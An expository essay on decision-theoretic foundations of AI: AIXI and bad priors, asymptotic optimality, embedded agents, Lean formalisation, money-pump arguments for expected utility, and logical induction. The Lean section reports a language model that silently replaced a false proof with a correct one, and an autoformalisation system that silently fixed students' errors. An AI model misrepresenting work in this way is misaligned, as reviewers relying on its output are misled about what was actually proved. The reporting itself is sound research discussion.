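| Deviate | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.091 |

The agent follows the dogma forever. It may well have worked out that the opposite guess would be correct, but that changes only the 1 in the bottom row. It does worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time. In general, AIXI with this prior never deviates from the dogma as long as following it has an expected future reward above ε under the ordinary prior. The theorem requires an agent that values rewards beyond the next one. If only the next reward counts, AIXI succeeds at prediction whatever the prior, because later punishment doesn't matter to it.

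Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure depends heavily on the choice of universal Turing machine. Whichever machine defines the measure, some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure is defined with a suitable machine.

Nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural, though the dogmatic prior can be criticised as contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that the machine behind it is unnatural, and hope that such examples will help in the search for a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no consistent ranking of the kind he wanted exists. Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. For the dogmatic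 machine, both translators may be short, since one needs only 4 bits when ε is 0.1 and the other must include a description of the dogma, which may be very simple. This requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use.

AIXI keeps one guarantee under any prior. As it continues to act, its estimate of the reward its own policy will bring approaches the true value. An agent with a dogmatic prior would therefore come to predict its own poor results accurately.

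### Optimal in the long run

A natural next requirement is that an agent should at least do well eventually. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes a strong and a weak form. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the value of its future rewards approaches the best it could get from its current position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time, so it can keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they take up a shrinking share of the rounds.

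Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) claimed that AIXI could asymptotically learn every relevant problem, and he later conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) refuted the conjecture by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, so it doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of universal Turing machine.

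Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no deterministic policy can meet the strong requirement uses an agent with two buttons, up and down. So far, up has always given a reward of ½ and down has given none. If this continues forever, the agent loses a fixed share of its value with each long run of down, so a strongly optimal agent must stop making such runs after some time T. Another computable environment looks exactly the same to this agent, but in it a long enough run of down after T unlocks a reward of 1 in every later round. The agent never discovers this reward because it no longer makes long runs of down.

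A weakly optimal agent can keep trying such runs more and more rarely. Lattimore and Hutter constructed one for the usual way of discounting future rewards, though for some other ways none exists. No computable policy will do, because an environment could calculate what the policy is about to do and reward only the opposite. (The function g defeated the list of primitive recursive functions in much the same way.)

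Better news came from Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s for choosing between uncertain options. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied an agent that

1. picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities,
2. follows the best policy for that environment for as many rounds as contain nearly all the discounted reward it cares about, and then
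3. updates its probabilities and picks again.

The expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value provably goes to zero in every environment in the class. If the environment also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, and the discounting is reasonably well behaved, then the average reward it loses per round compared with the best policy provably goes to zero too.

Many bad agents also satisfy these criteria. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no action there would do better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that meets even the strong requirement, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead. An agent that destroys itself in the first round and receives 0 reward ever after also meets that requirement.

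It isn't clear that a good agent should be asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues note that such an agent has to explore every trap in case it hides a large reward. They also give an example where exploring is wasteful even without traps. A machine has one arm that always gives a reward of 0.99 and a hundred others, one of which gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Over 100 rounds, an agent that maximises expected reward pulls the safe arm every time and gets 1 less in total than an agent that knew the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one, so it gets about 50 less. AIXI's failure to explore, which looks like a defect when its prior is dogmatic, is therefore sensible in this example.

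### An agent inside its environment

Theorems about AIXI also assume that the true environment is on the list of environments AIXI considers. That list contains only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is too hard to compute even in that sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) observes that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not on the first one's list, so the usual theorems don't apply to it.

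The most obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions as part of the sequence, instead of treating them as outside inputs. People had generally assumed this would fail. Cole Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, using a variant they call joint AIXI.

One theorem about joint AIXI uses an environment in which each percept is a copy of the action just taken. A person would spot the pattern within a few rounds, but the theorem shows that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the action. These sequences have to be uncomputable, and the proof constructs them adversarially. In practice joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce such a sequence. The theorem therefore establishes that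 the predictor can fail, but leaves open whether the agent does.

The failure also depends on a technicality in Solomonoff's prior, whose probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1 because it allows for programs that stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn every deterministic environment on the list, including the copying one. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance.

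Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach that uses reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. With such an oracle, an AIXI-like agent is no harder to compute than the environments on its list, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. But it still has unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation because it is unclear how such an agent would respond to a chance to improve its own program.

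### What a machine can check

The discussion so far has assumed that proofs are correct, but long proofs often contain errors. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof with no gaps and no added axioms, there is very little reason to doubt that the theorem follows from the definitions. By 2026, AI systems could write long proofs in Lean. OpenAI published Lean code alongside its announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time.

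For a small field with few people to referee long arguments, this could be a great help. But the kernel checks the statement someone typed, which may not be the one they meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a standard theorem: every continuous function on a compact set (a closed interval, for example) attains its maximum. In a correct translation, there is a point x such that, for every point y, f(y) ≤ f(x). If the translator swaps the order of x and y, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is true of every function because x can be y itself. Another version is false because it omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point.

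Like Pareto optimality, the version with the swapped order is true of everything, so it doesn't distinguish the case of interest from any other. Lean would accept a proof of it, and would also have accepted Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, because that proof is correct.

A better program can catch many such mistakes, for instance by comparing a translation with the original text. But the idea the author intends is informal, so someone still has to judge whether the formal statement captures it, as with Turing's definition.

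A correct Lean proof may not show that the argument it is supposed to translate is sound. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The false proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression is 1 but this product is −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the original argument would have been misled.

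They found milder mismatches in OpenAI's work. In one lemma, the written paper states a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the written lemmas still need ordinary review.

Silent correction is a common cause of such mismatches. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student had made a small slip, such as omitting a matrix transpose, and the system fixed it because the Lean code would not compile otherwise.

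*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) argues that people use a proof for more than establishing that a theorem is true. Lean's confirmation that every policy is Pareto optimal would have been enough to discredit the criterion. The buddy environments in the written proof also showed why every policy is Pareto optimal, and that a smaller class of environments would not make the criterion useful.

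Lean can still help to test a standard of optimality if someone thinks to state the right claim. *FaithformBench* (2026) notes that Lean's kernel can certify that a statement is false by accepting a proof of its negation. Before relying on a standard, its proposer could therefore try to prove in Lean that at least one policy fails it. For Pareto optimality over all computable environments, that attempt would fail, and the negation, that every policy meets the standard, has a proof less than a page long.

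## Why should an ideal agent obey the axioms of rational choice?

Hutter's theorems about AIXI assume that an ideal agent maximises an expected value. The usual argument for this assumption has two parts. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences obey four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Others then argued that an agent that breaks the axioms will, in some situations, pay for things it could have had for free. Nobody disputes the proof, but the second part needs more assumptions than many who use it have noticed.

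### Four axioms and what follows from them

The axioms are about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. If it also weakly prefers Y to X, it is indifferent between them. Otherwise it strictly prefers X.

| Axiom | What it requires | Someone who breaks it |
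|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y or Y to X | Cannot compare an apple with an orange, yet isn't indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z | Prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it still does after mixing each with the same chance of Z | Prefers a sure $1 million to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million |
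| Continuity | If the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | Would never give up Y for a chance of X if there were any risk at all of Z |

In the Independence example, the second pair of gambles adds a one-third chance of getting nothing to each option in the first pair. Like many of Allais's subjects, the person chooses the million when it is certain, but chooses the gamble with the bigger prize when neither option is certain.

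Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences obey all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. For example, if $3 million has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, an agent that is indifferent between a sure $1 million and an 80% chance of $3 million assigns $1 million a utility of 0.8. For this agent, a 2/3 chance of $1 million has an expected utility of about 0.53 and a 1/3 chance of $3 million has one of about 0.33, so it can't choose as the person in the table does.

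The utilities just summarise the agent's preferences, and the agent doesn't have to calculate anything. The theorem also doesn't give anyone a reason to obey the axioms. Most people use money-pump arguments to provide that reason.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is a book-length defence of these arguments. In one example, a woman can have coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She can't taste a difference of one lump, and when two cups taste the same she prefers the one with less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and of those two she prefers the sweeter. So she prefers one lump (A) to two (B), two to three (C), and three to one.

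Suppose she has cup A and will pay $1 for any swap to a cup she prefers.

| Swap | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | She prefers three lumps to one | $1 |
| C for B | She prefers two lumps to three | $2 |
| B for A | She prefers one lump to two | $3 |

She has the cup she started with and is $3 poorer, and she would gladly go round again.

She might do better if she knew what was coming. At the last swap she would pay to get A back, so accepting the second swap really means ending up with A and $3 less. She prefers to keep C, so she stops after paying $1 for a cup she wanted. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the simple pump, and he offers another one that works on people who have it. The trader makes up to three offers, and the deal ends as soon as she accepts one:

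1. keep A and pay $1,
2. swap A for B at no charge, or
3. swap A for C at no charge.

She could keep cup A for free by refusing all the trader's offers. But she knows that she would accept C if the trader offered it. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, so she would accept B. Refusing to pay at the start would then leave her with B, which she likes less than keeping A and paying a dollar, so she pays. Her decision is sensible given what she would do later, and Gustafsson blames her preferences for putting her in that position.

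A similar argument, known as a Dutch book, applies to probabilities. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely and no rain is also 60% likely will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and get back $1, so they lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. A bookmaker can arrange a sure loss like this exactly when someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, uses imaginary traders in a related way.

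### From a sure loss to expected utility

In AI safety, people have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out one influential version in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. To get from sure losses to a useful conclusion about expected utility, the argument needs four premises:

1. An agent that breaks any one of the axioms is open to a sure loss.
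2. The agents in question will avoid being open to such losses, or rationally ought to.
3. An agent that obeys all the axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. Maximising expected utility rules out some kinds of behaviour.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Everything else on the list needs a separate defence, and critics have attacked every item.

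Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money pump for Continuity. Suppose someone will not accept any risk of a particular disaster, however small. She would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, and the same amount to remove a risk of one in a billion. That may be strange, but it isn't a sure loss, because she gets a lower risk for her penny. A money pump therefore doesn't establish Continuity, though one can keep it as a simplifying assumption, or drop it and use a more general theory of choice.

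### The egg and the wedding album

Completeness matters more, because no utility function can represent incomplete preferences and Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can violate Completeness without ever suffering a sure loss.

An agent that has to pick one of two options can still violate Completeness, because it may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot if it gains an eleventh. Someone who is torn between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may be just as torn if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley says that she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album. Adding a dollar is an imperfect test, because someone whose indifferences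 are not transitive could respond in the same way and still have complete preferences. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out the exact conditions of rationality under which such tests reveal incompleteness.

Now suppose that she owns the egg. A trader offers to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and end up with her own egg and a dollar less, but her preferences don't require her to. Thornley suggests that she never take anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has swapped the egg for the album, she then refuses the egg minus a dollar. She is content to keep the album because she doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to it.

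Thornley also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its strict preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. It moves on only if it doesn't prefer X to both Y and Z. If it moves on and prefers X to Y, the rule forbids Y, so it has to take Z. Taking Z would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z, so it wouldn't have moved on.

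Thornley says that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems stating that an agent is liable to choose something it considers worse unless it maximises expected utility. He reviews the results that people had cited as examples. Most of them, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't involve such losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem also does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

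Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a small theorem. Suppose that an agent has a price for switching from any possible world to any other, and that no series of switches returns it to where it began at a net loss. If it would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, then it would have to receive money to go from the third back to the first. Otherwise the three switches would form a money pump. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes Completeness, as Shah acknowledged, because it gives the agent a price for every switch. They agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether anyone had been seriously misled.

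Gustafsson has a cleverer pump for incomplete preferences. The woman again owns the egg, and the deal ends when she accepts an offer:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | She keeps the egg and pays $1 | She gets the second offer |
| Second | She keeps the egg and pays $2 | She gets the third offer |
| Third | She gets the album | She gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | She gets the album and pays $1 | She keeps the egg for free |

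Assume that a dollar or two never settles her choice between egg and album, so that she might choose either option at the fourth offer. If she declines the album at the third offer, she could then end up with the album minus a dollar, which is worse, and she could not end up with anything better than the album. Gustafsson argues that she ought therefore to accept the album as a precaution. But then she might also choose either option at the second offer, and could end up paying $2. By the same reasoning, she ought to pay $1 at the start, though she could have kept the egg for free.

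Thornley's rule lets her avoid this. She can refuse the first three offers, and having turned down the album, she will also refuse the album minus a dollar. Gustafsson objects to this kind of plan-keeping because the free album is no longer available by the fourth offer. He holds that only the options still available should affect a choice, and she never preferred the egg to the album minus a dollar, so abandoning the plan would not be irrational.

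*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that reasoning like this treats agents as if they had no memory. Gustafsson can fairly reply that remembering a past option doesn't make it available again. But Thornley only needs the agent to be able to keep to the plan without acting against her preferences, even if rationality doesn't require her to keep to it. Gustafsson accepts that keeping to the plan is compatible with his principle about past options, so he has to claim that going past the first offer is irrational even for an agent who is certain that she will keep to the plan. That is hard to believe of an agent that reliably follows rules, and an engineer might well be able to build one. This matters in practice because some proposals for AI that would not resist shutdown rely on incomplete preferences.

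The money pump against the coffee drinker withstands these objections because it doesn't assume Completeness, and an agent with the same preferences who followed a rule to avoid the pump would have to refuse swaps that she strictly prefers. So the case against cyclic preferences is a good deal stronger than the case for maximising expected utility.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's best-known objection is to the last premise, that maximising expected utility rules out some behaviour. Suppose the coffee drinker goes round her circle all day at $3 a time. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of the world in which she does this, and 0 to every other history, she maximises utility perfectly. The same construction works for a stone, or for a robot that twitches at random. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states the consequence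 that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. It therefore can't imply that an AI will have goals in the ordinary sense, let alone dangerous ones.

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the objection technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. One way to restore the connection is to limit what utilities can depend on. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, has them depend only on the state of the world at some final time. If the coffee drinker cares only about the cup and the money she has at the end of the day, and would rather have more money, her day of swapping was a mistake, because she could have stayed at home and ended the day with the same cup and more money.

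Gustafsson also needs to restrict what counts as a different outcome. Otherwise, the coffee drinker could insist that "cup A, paid for when I could have had it free" is a different outcome from "cup A, paid for", and that she likes the first less than cup B. She could explain away any inconsistency this way. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever it would be irrational to prefer one to the other, and he argues that it is irrational to care about being money-pumped for its own sake. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice.

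Restricting utilities answers the objection but makes the argument much less appealing. People hoped to learn something about advanced AI from consistency alone, without knowing what it would want. If utilities may depend on only some features of the world, someone has to say which, and that requires knowledge of the AI. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that there is still a pressure towards goals. That seems plausible for a system that already cares about something and keeps wasting it, but it is less clear where the pressure would come from in a system that doesn't yet care about anything.

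### Would an advanced AI avoid sure losses?

Even if every violation of the axioms made a sure loss possible, an advanced AI might still violate some of them. The reason to expect otherwise is that developers and competition will push AI systems to become more capable, and accepting a sure loss looks like incompetence. The philosopher Adam Bales thinks this pressure is real but too weak to produce perfect consistency.

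He points to company boards, which operate under fierce competition. Suppose that Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one, so its preferences form a circle like the coffee drinker's. Companies still vote by majority, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the circle or because voting has other advantages.

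An AI might be in the same position. Its inconsistent preferences would lead to an actual loss only if somebody knew about them, wanted to exploit them and had the right goods to trade. A would-be exploiter could also use other methods, such as lying or knowing more about the stock market, and obeying the axioms doesn't protect against those. Consistency also takes effort that could go into something more useful, like a better understanding of markets, and working out the best choice in every possible situation can take an impossible amount of computation.

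An AI with circular preferences might have a reason not to build a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with transitive preferences would have to lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor preferred A to C, for example, it would spend resources on getting A instead of C, which the original AI would think made things worse.

Bales concludes that competition will probably make advanced AI closer to consistent, especially in situations it often encounters. This conclusion is reasonable, but much weaker than that of the original argument.

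Gustafsson's argument doesn't require money pumps to ever happen. He assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force a sure loss in some possible situation, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. He is defending a norm, whereas Bales is assessing a prediction about what AI systems will do. Gustafsson's assumption can't support such a prediction, because an engineer has no reason to prepare a system for traders who will never turn up.

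### Measuring the preferences of language models

The prediction can at least be tested. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, analysed language models' choices across a wide range of scenarios. They tested whether a consistent utility function could account for the models' stated preferences, and whether those utilities behaved as expected utility theory requires. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. They take this as a sign that value systems emerge in the models without anyone putting them there, and warn that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to control them.

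How impressive a model's consistency is depends on how consistent random answers would be. Three options form three pairs, which allow eight patterns of answers. Two of these are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered by tossing a fair coin would therefore give circular answers for a quarter of all triples on average. If a model does so much less often, its answers have some real structure.

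That structure need not consist of values. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option never makes cyclic choices, but nobody would say it values alphabetical order. Shah's objection applies here too, since a utility function can fit behaviour that has nothing to do with goals. A more capable model might also be more consistent because it has learned more accurately how people usually rank things. The evidence for values would be stronger if the same utilities also predicted what a model does when it has a task to carry out and something to lose by it.

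Pairwise choices can't establish Completeness either. A model that has to name one of two options will name one whether it prefers that option, is indifferent or has a preferential gap. An experimenter could look for gaps by slightly improving one option and asking again, as with the egg and the extra dollar.

The results count somewhat against Bales's doubts, because consistency rose with capability, as the original argument implies it should. But they can't show that the axioms are correct norms. If the most capable models had been the least consistent, a defender of the axioms could have said that the models were making mistakes, as Savage said of himself. It would be more relevant to apply Gilboa's test by pointing out to a model that its answers form a circle and seeing whether it changes one. However, a language model's training text probably includes many books that describe circular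 preferences as irrational, so the model might change its answer only because it was trained on them.

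## How can a list of requirements support a model?

Dutch book arguments support the laws of probability, but no real reasoner could obey those laws. The laws require an agent to be at least as confident of a conclusion as of the premises that imply it, even if nobody has noticed the implication. For example, suppose an agent is considering the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. The agent must therefore be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent must give it a probability of zero. Either way, the laws rule out a probability of about 10%, which is the sensible answer for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

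Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this assumption that the agent knows everything that follows from what it believes. The assumption makes Dutch books far too easy. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit of π can buy or sell a 10-cent ticket on it and be certain of a profit, even though the customer's only mistake is not having calculated it too. Bayes' rule doesn't help, because it covers learning from observations, such as seeing how a coin landed, and people learn the digits of π by thinking.

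*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposes a model of a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. There was no agreed answer to compare the model with, so the paper checks it against a list of requirements.

### Seventeen requirements

Researchers who don't know what a solution looks like can still write down what they would want from one. They call the items on such a list desiderata. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen, mostly from earlier work, and their model meets twelve of them, at least on some reading:

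| What a good reasoner does | Goes back at least to |
|---|---|
| Uses a method that a computer could carry out | 1950 |
| Would become logically consistent, given unlimited time | 1964 |
| Is roughly consistent well before that | 1950 |
| With nothing better to go on, uses the rate at which similar claims are true | 1967 |
| Is right about 30% of the time when it says 30% | Pascal |
| Is never certain without proof | 1962 |
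| Gives some probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | 2012 |
| Given unlimited time, predicts data as well as Solomonoff's prior does | 1964, for prediction alone |
| Roughly follows Bayes' rule | 1950 |
| Knows what it believes | 1962 |
| Expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones | 1902 |
| Cannot in practice fall victim to a Dutch book | 1967 |

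Earlier proposals had met only some of the requirements. In 2013 Hutter and others described probabilities with many attractive properties, but no computer can even approximate them. Demski's 2012 method is computable and becomes consistent in the limit. This is not hard to achieve, at least for statements that have a proof, since a program could give every statement a probability of 0 and change it to 1 when a proof turns up. But such a program never guesses, and people want a theory of this kind to produce good guesses.

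The model fails three of the five remaining requirements. One is that a reasoner should approach certainty about a general law as it sees more and more instances of it, and no method can combine this with the requirements in the top two rows of the table. The model is also too slow for practical use, and it doesn't direct its thinking towards the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model meets the last two requirements, which are to give sensible answers to questions like "what if this theorem were false?" and to explain how old evidence can support a newly invented theory.

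### A market without free money

In the model, the reasoner expresses probabilities as prices. Every day it posts a price for each statement, with 75 cents standing for a probability of 75%. It has to buy and sell shares in the statements at these prices, and a share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow source of proofs, such as a community of mathematicians, adds theorems to a public list.

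A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and places orders. It counts as efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

Traders usually hold shares in statements that nobody has settled, so the definition uses a range of possible values for their holdings. Each value comes from one way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems listed so far and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

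Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem joins the list of proved theorems on day 10, the most the trader could have lost is the $4.50 it had spent by day 9. From day 10 every share is worth $1, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. This market is not a logical inductor, because the trader's profit grows without limit while its possible loss is capped.

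Traders can also profit from statements that the axioms cannot settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, every labelling that fits the list makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The criterion is a weaker form of the Dutch book condition, which rules out a sure loss to anyone, including a bookmaker who knows all of mathematics. The criterion rules out only unlimited losses to opponents with limited computing power.

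### Can anything meet the criterion?

A criterion can be too easy to meet, as Pareto optimality was for AIXI. The logical induction criterion excludes something, since the 50-cent market fails it. It could still be impossible to meet. If it were, there would be no logical inductors, and every theorem about them would be vacuously true and useless.

Self-reference makes this a serious worry. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents the sentence is true, so a trader should buy it, and at 50 cents or more it is false, so a trader should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents therefore profits at any price. To prevent this, Garrabrant and colleagues require orders to change continuously with prices. For example, a trader might buy 1 − 2p shares at a price of p dollars, which means buying 0.4 shares at 30 cents,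 doing nothing at 50 cents and selling 0.4 shares at 70 cents. They needed this restriction to make the proof work, but they also compare it to seeing prices with only finite precision, which is a reasonable reading.

With it in place, they could describe an algorithm that produces a logical inductor:

1. List all the efficient traders.
2. Make a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and scale down each copy's orders so that it can never lose more than its budget.
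3. Merge the copies into one big trader, giving the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). The copies can lose at most $2 between them after weighting, so if any trader could exploit the market, the big trader could too.
4. On each day n, look at the big trader's plan and set prices at which it can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever statements are true.

The fourth step raises the price of anything the big trader would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that these adjustments stop at some set of prices. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. A computer can find prices close enough to these by trying one set after another. The big trader's total gain then stays below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is $1. It therefore doesn't exploit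 the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

An existence proof like this shows that the criterion is consistent and that a single reasoner can have all the properties that follow from it. It does not show that a good reasoner ought to meet the criterion, which is a separate, conceptual claim.

### The price of a digit

One of those properties concerns claims like "this digit of π is a 7". To make the digits hard to calculate, Garrabrant and colleagues choose them with the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In the function's usual form, the statements for days 1, 2 and 3 are about the 3rd, 7th and 61st digits, and the statement for day 4 is about a digit whose position is too large a number for anyone to write out in full.

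Suppose that on day after day the new statement costs 15 cents. A trader can sell one share, wait until the mathematicians have settled that digit, and then sell another. If sevens turn up a tenth of the time, 1,000 sales bring in $150 and cost about $100, for a profit of about $50, and 10,000 sales make about $500. By waiting, the trader never has more than 85 cents at stake on unsettled digits. An early run of sevens could put it behind, but only by a limited amount. It therefore exploits the market. If the price stayed at 6 cents, a trader could buy instead, paying $60 for 1,000 shares that return about $100. In a logical inductor, then, the price of each day's new statement has to approach 10 cents. (Much later, when a proof settles a particular digit, the price of that statement goes to $1 or zero.)

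The theorem applies only if sevens make up a tenth of the digits in any selection that an efficient trader could pick out using the prices. Nobody has proved this, or even that a tenth of all the digits of π are sevens, though the digits calculated so far look that way.

Other properties follow by similar arguments. If exactly one of three statements must be true and their prices add up to $1.10, a trader can sell one share of each and keep 10 cents whichever is true, so the prices of such trios must eventually add up to $1. If a simple program generates a stream of theorems, the inductor eventually gives the nth one a price near $1 by day n, even if its proof won't appear for millions of years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after enough of them had turned out to be correct.

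### Ten requirements from one condition

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two of the requirements, computability and resistance to Dutch books, and then derived the other ten. They call this evidence that the criterion captures part of what it means to handle uncertainty about logic well.

The market criterion gains support from meeting all ten requirements because it does so without simply listing them. It doesn't mention digits, calibration or self-knowledge, so its designers had little room to adjust it to each requirement. If resistance to exploitation had nothing to do with good reasoning, it would be a strange coincidence that so many marks of good reasoning follow from it. Scientists value a theory for a similar reason when it explains many separate facts with a few laws.

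But the similarity to a successful prediction is limited. Neptune was where Adams and Leverrier calculated it would be, regardless of what anyone thought a planet ought to do, whereas these requirements come from people's judgments about good reasoning. Many of those people worked in the same Bayesian tradition and could share a mistake, just as two definitions of computation once picked out exactly the same functions, the primitive recursive ones, and were both too narrow.

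The ten successes are also far from independent. Nearly all the derivations use the idea that a trader can profit if prices ignore a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues give this argument informally before they prove anything. Anyone who accepts it should expect most of the list to follow, so the tenth derivation adds much less support than the first.

Researchers can drop a requirement that their model doesn't meet, whereas astronomers couldn't discard the observed orbit of Mercury when Newton's theory failed to predict it. For instance, Garrabrant and colleagues doubt whether a good reasoner must always know what it knows.

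Results that weren't on the list are better evidence in this respect, since nobody could have chosen the criterion to produce them. For example, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability near 1, by day n, to the claim that the axioms of arithmetic yield no contradiction in a proof shorter than f(n) symbols, for any computable function f. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this result is unimpressive alone, because a program that treats every theory as consistent until someone finds a contradiction would do the same. But that program would treat inconsistent theories as consistent for a very long time, whereas if an efficient program generates a series of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to assign a low probability to their consistency long before anyone could find the contradictions.

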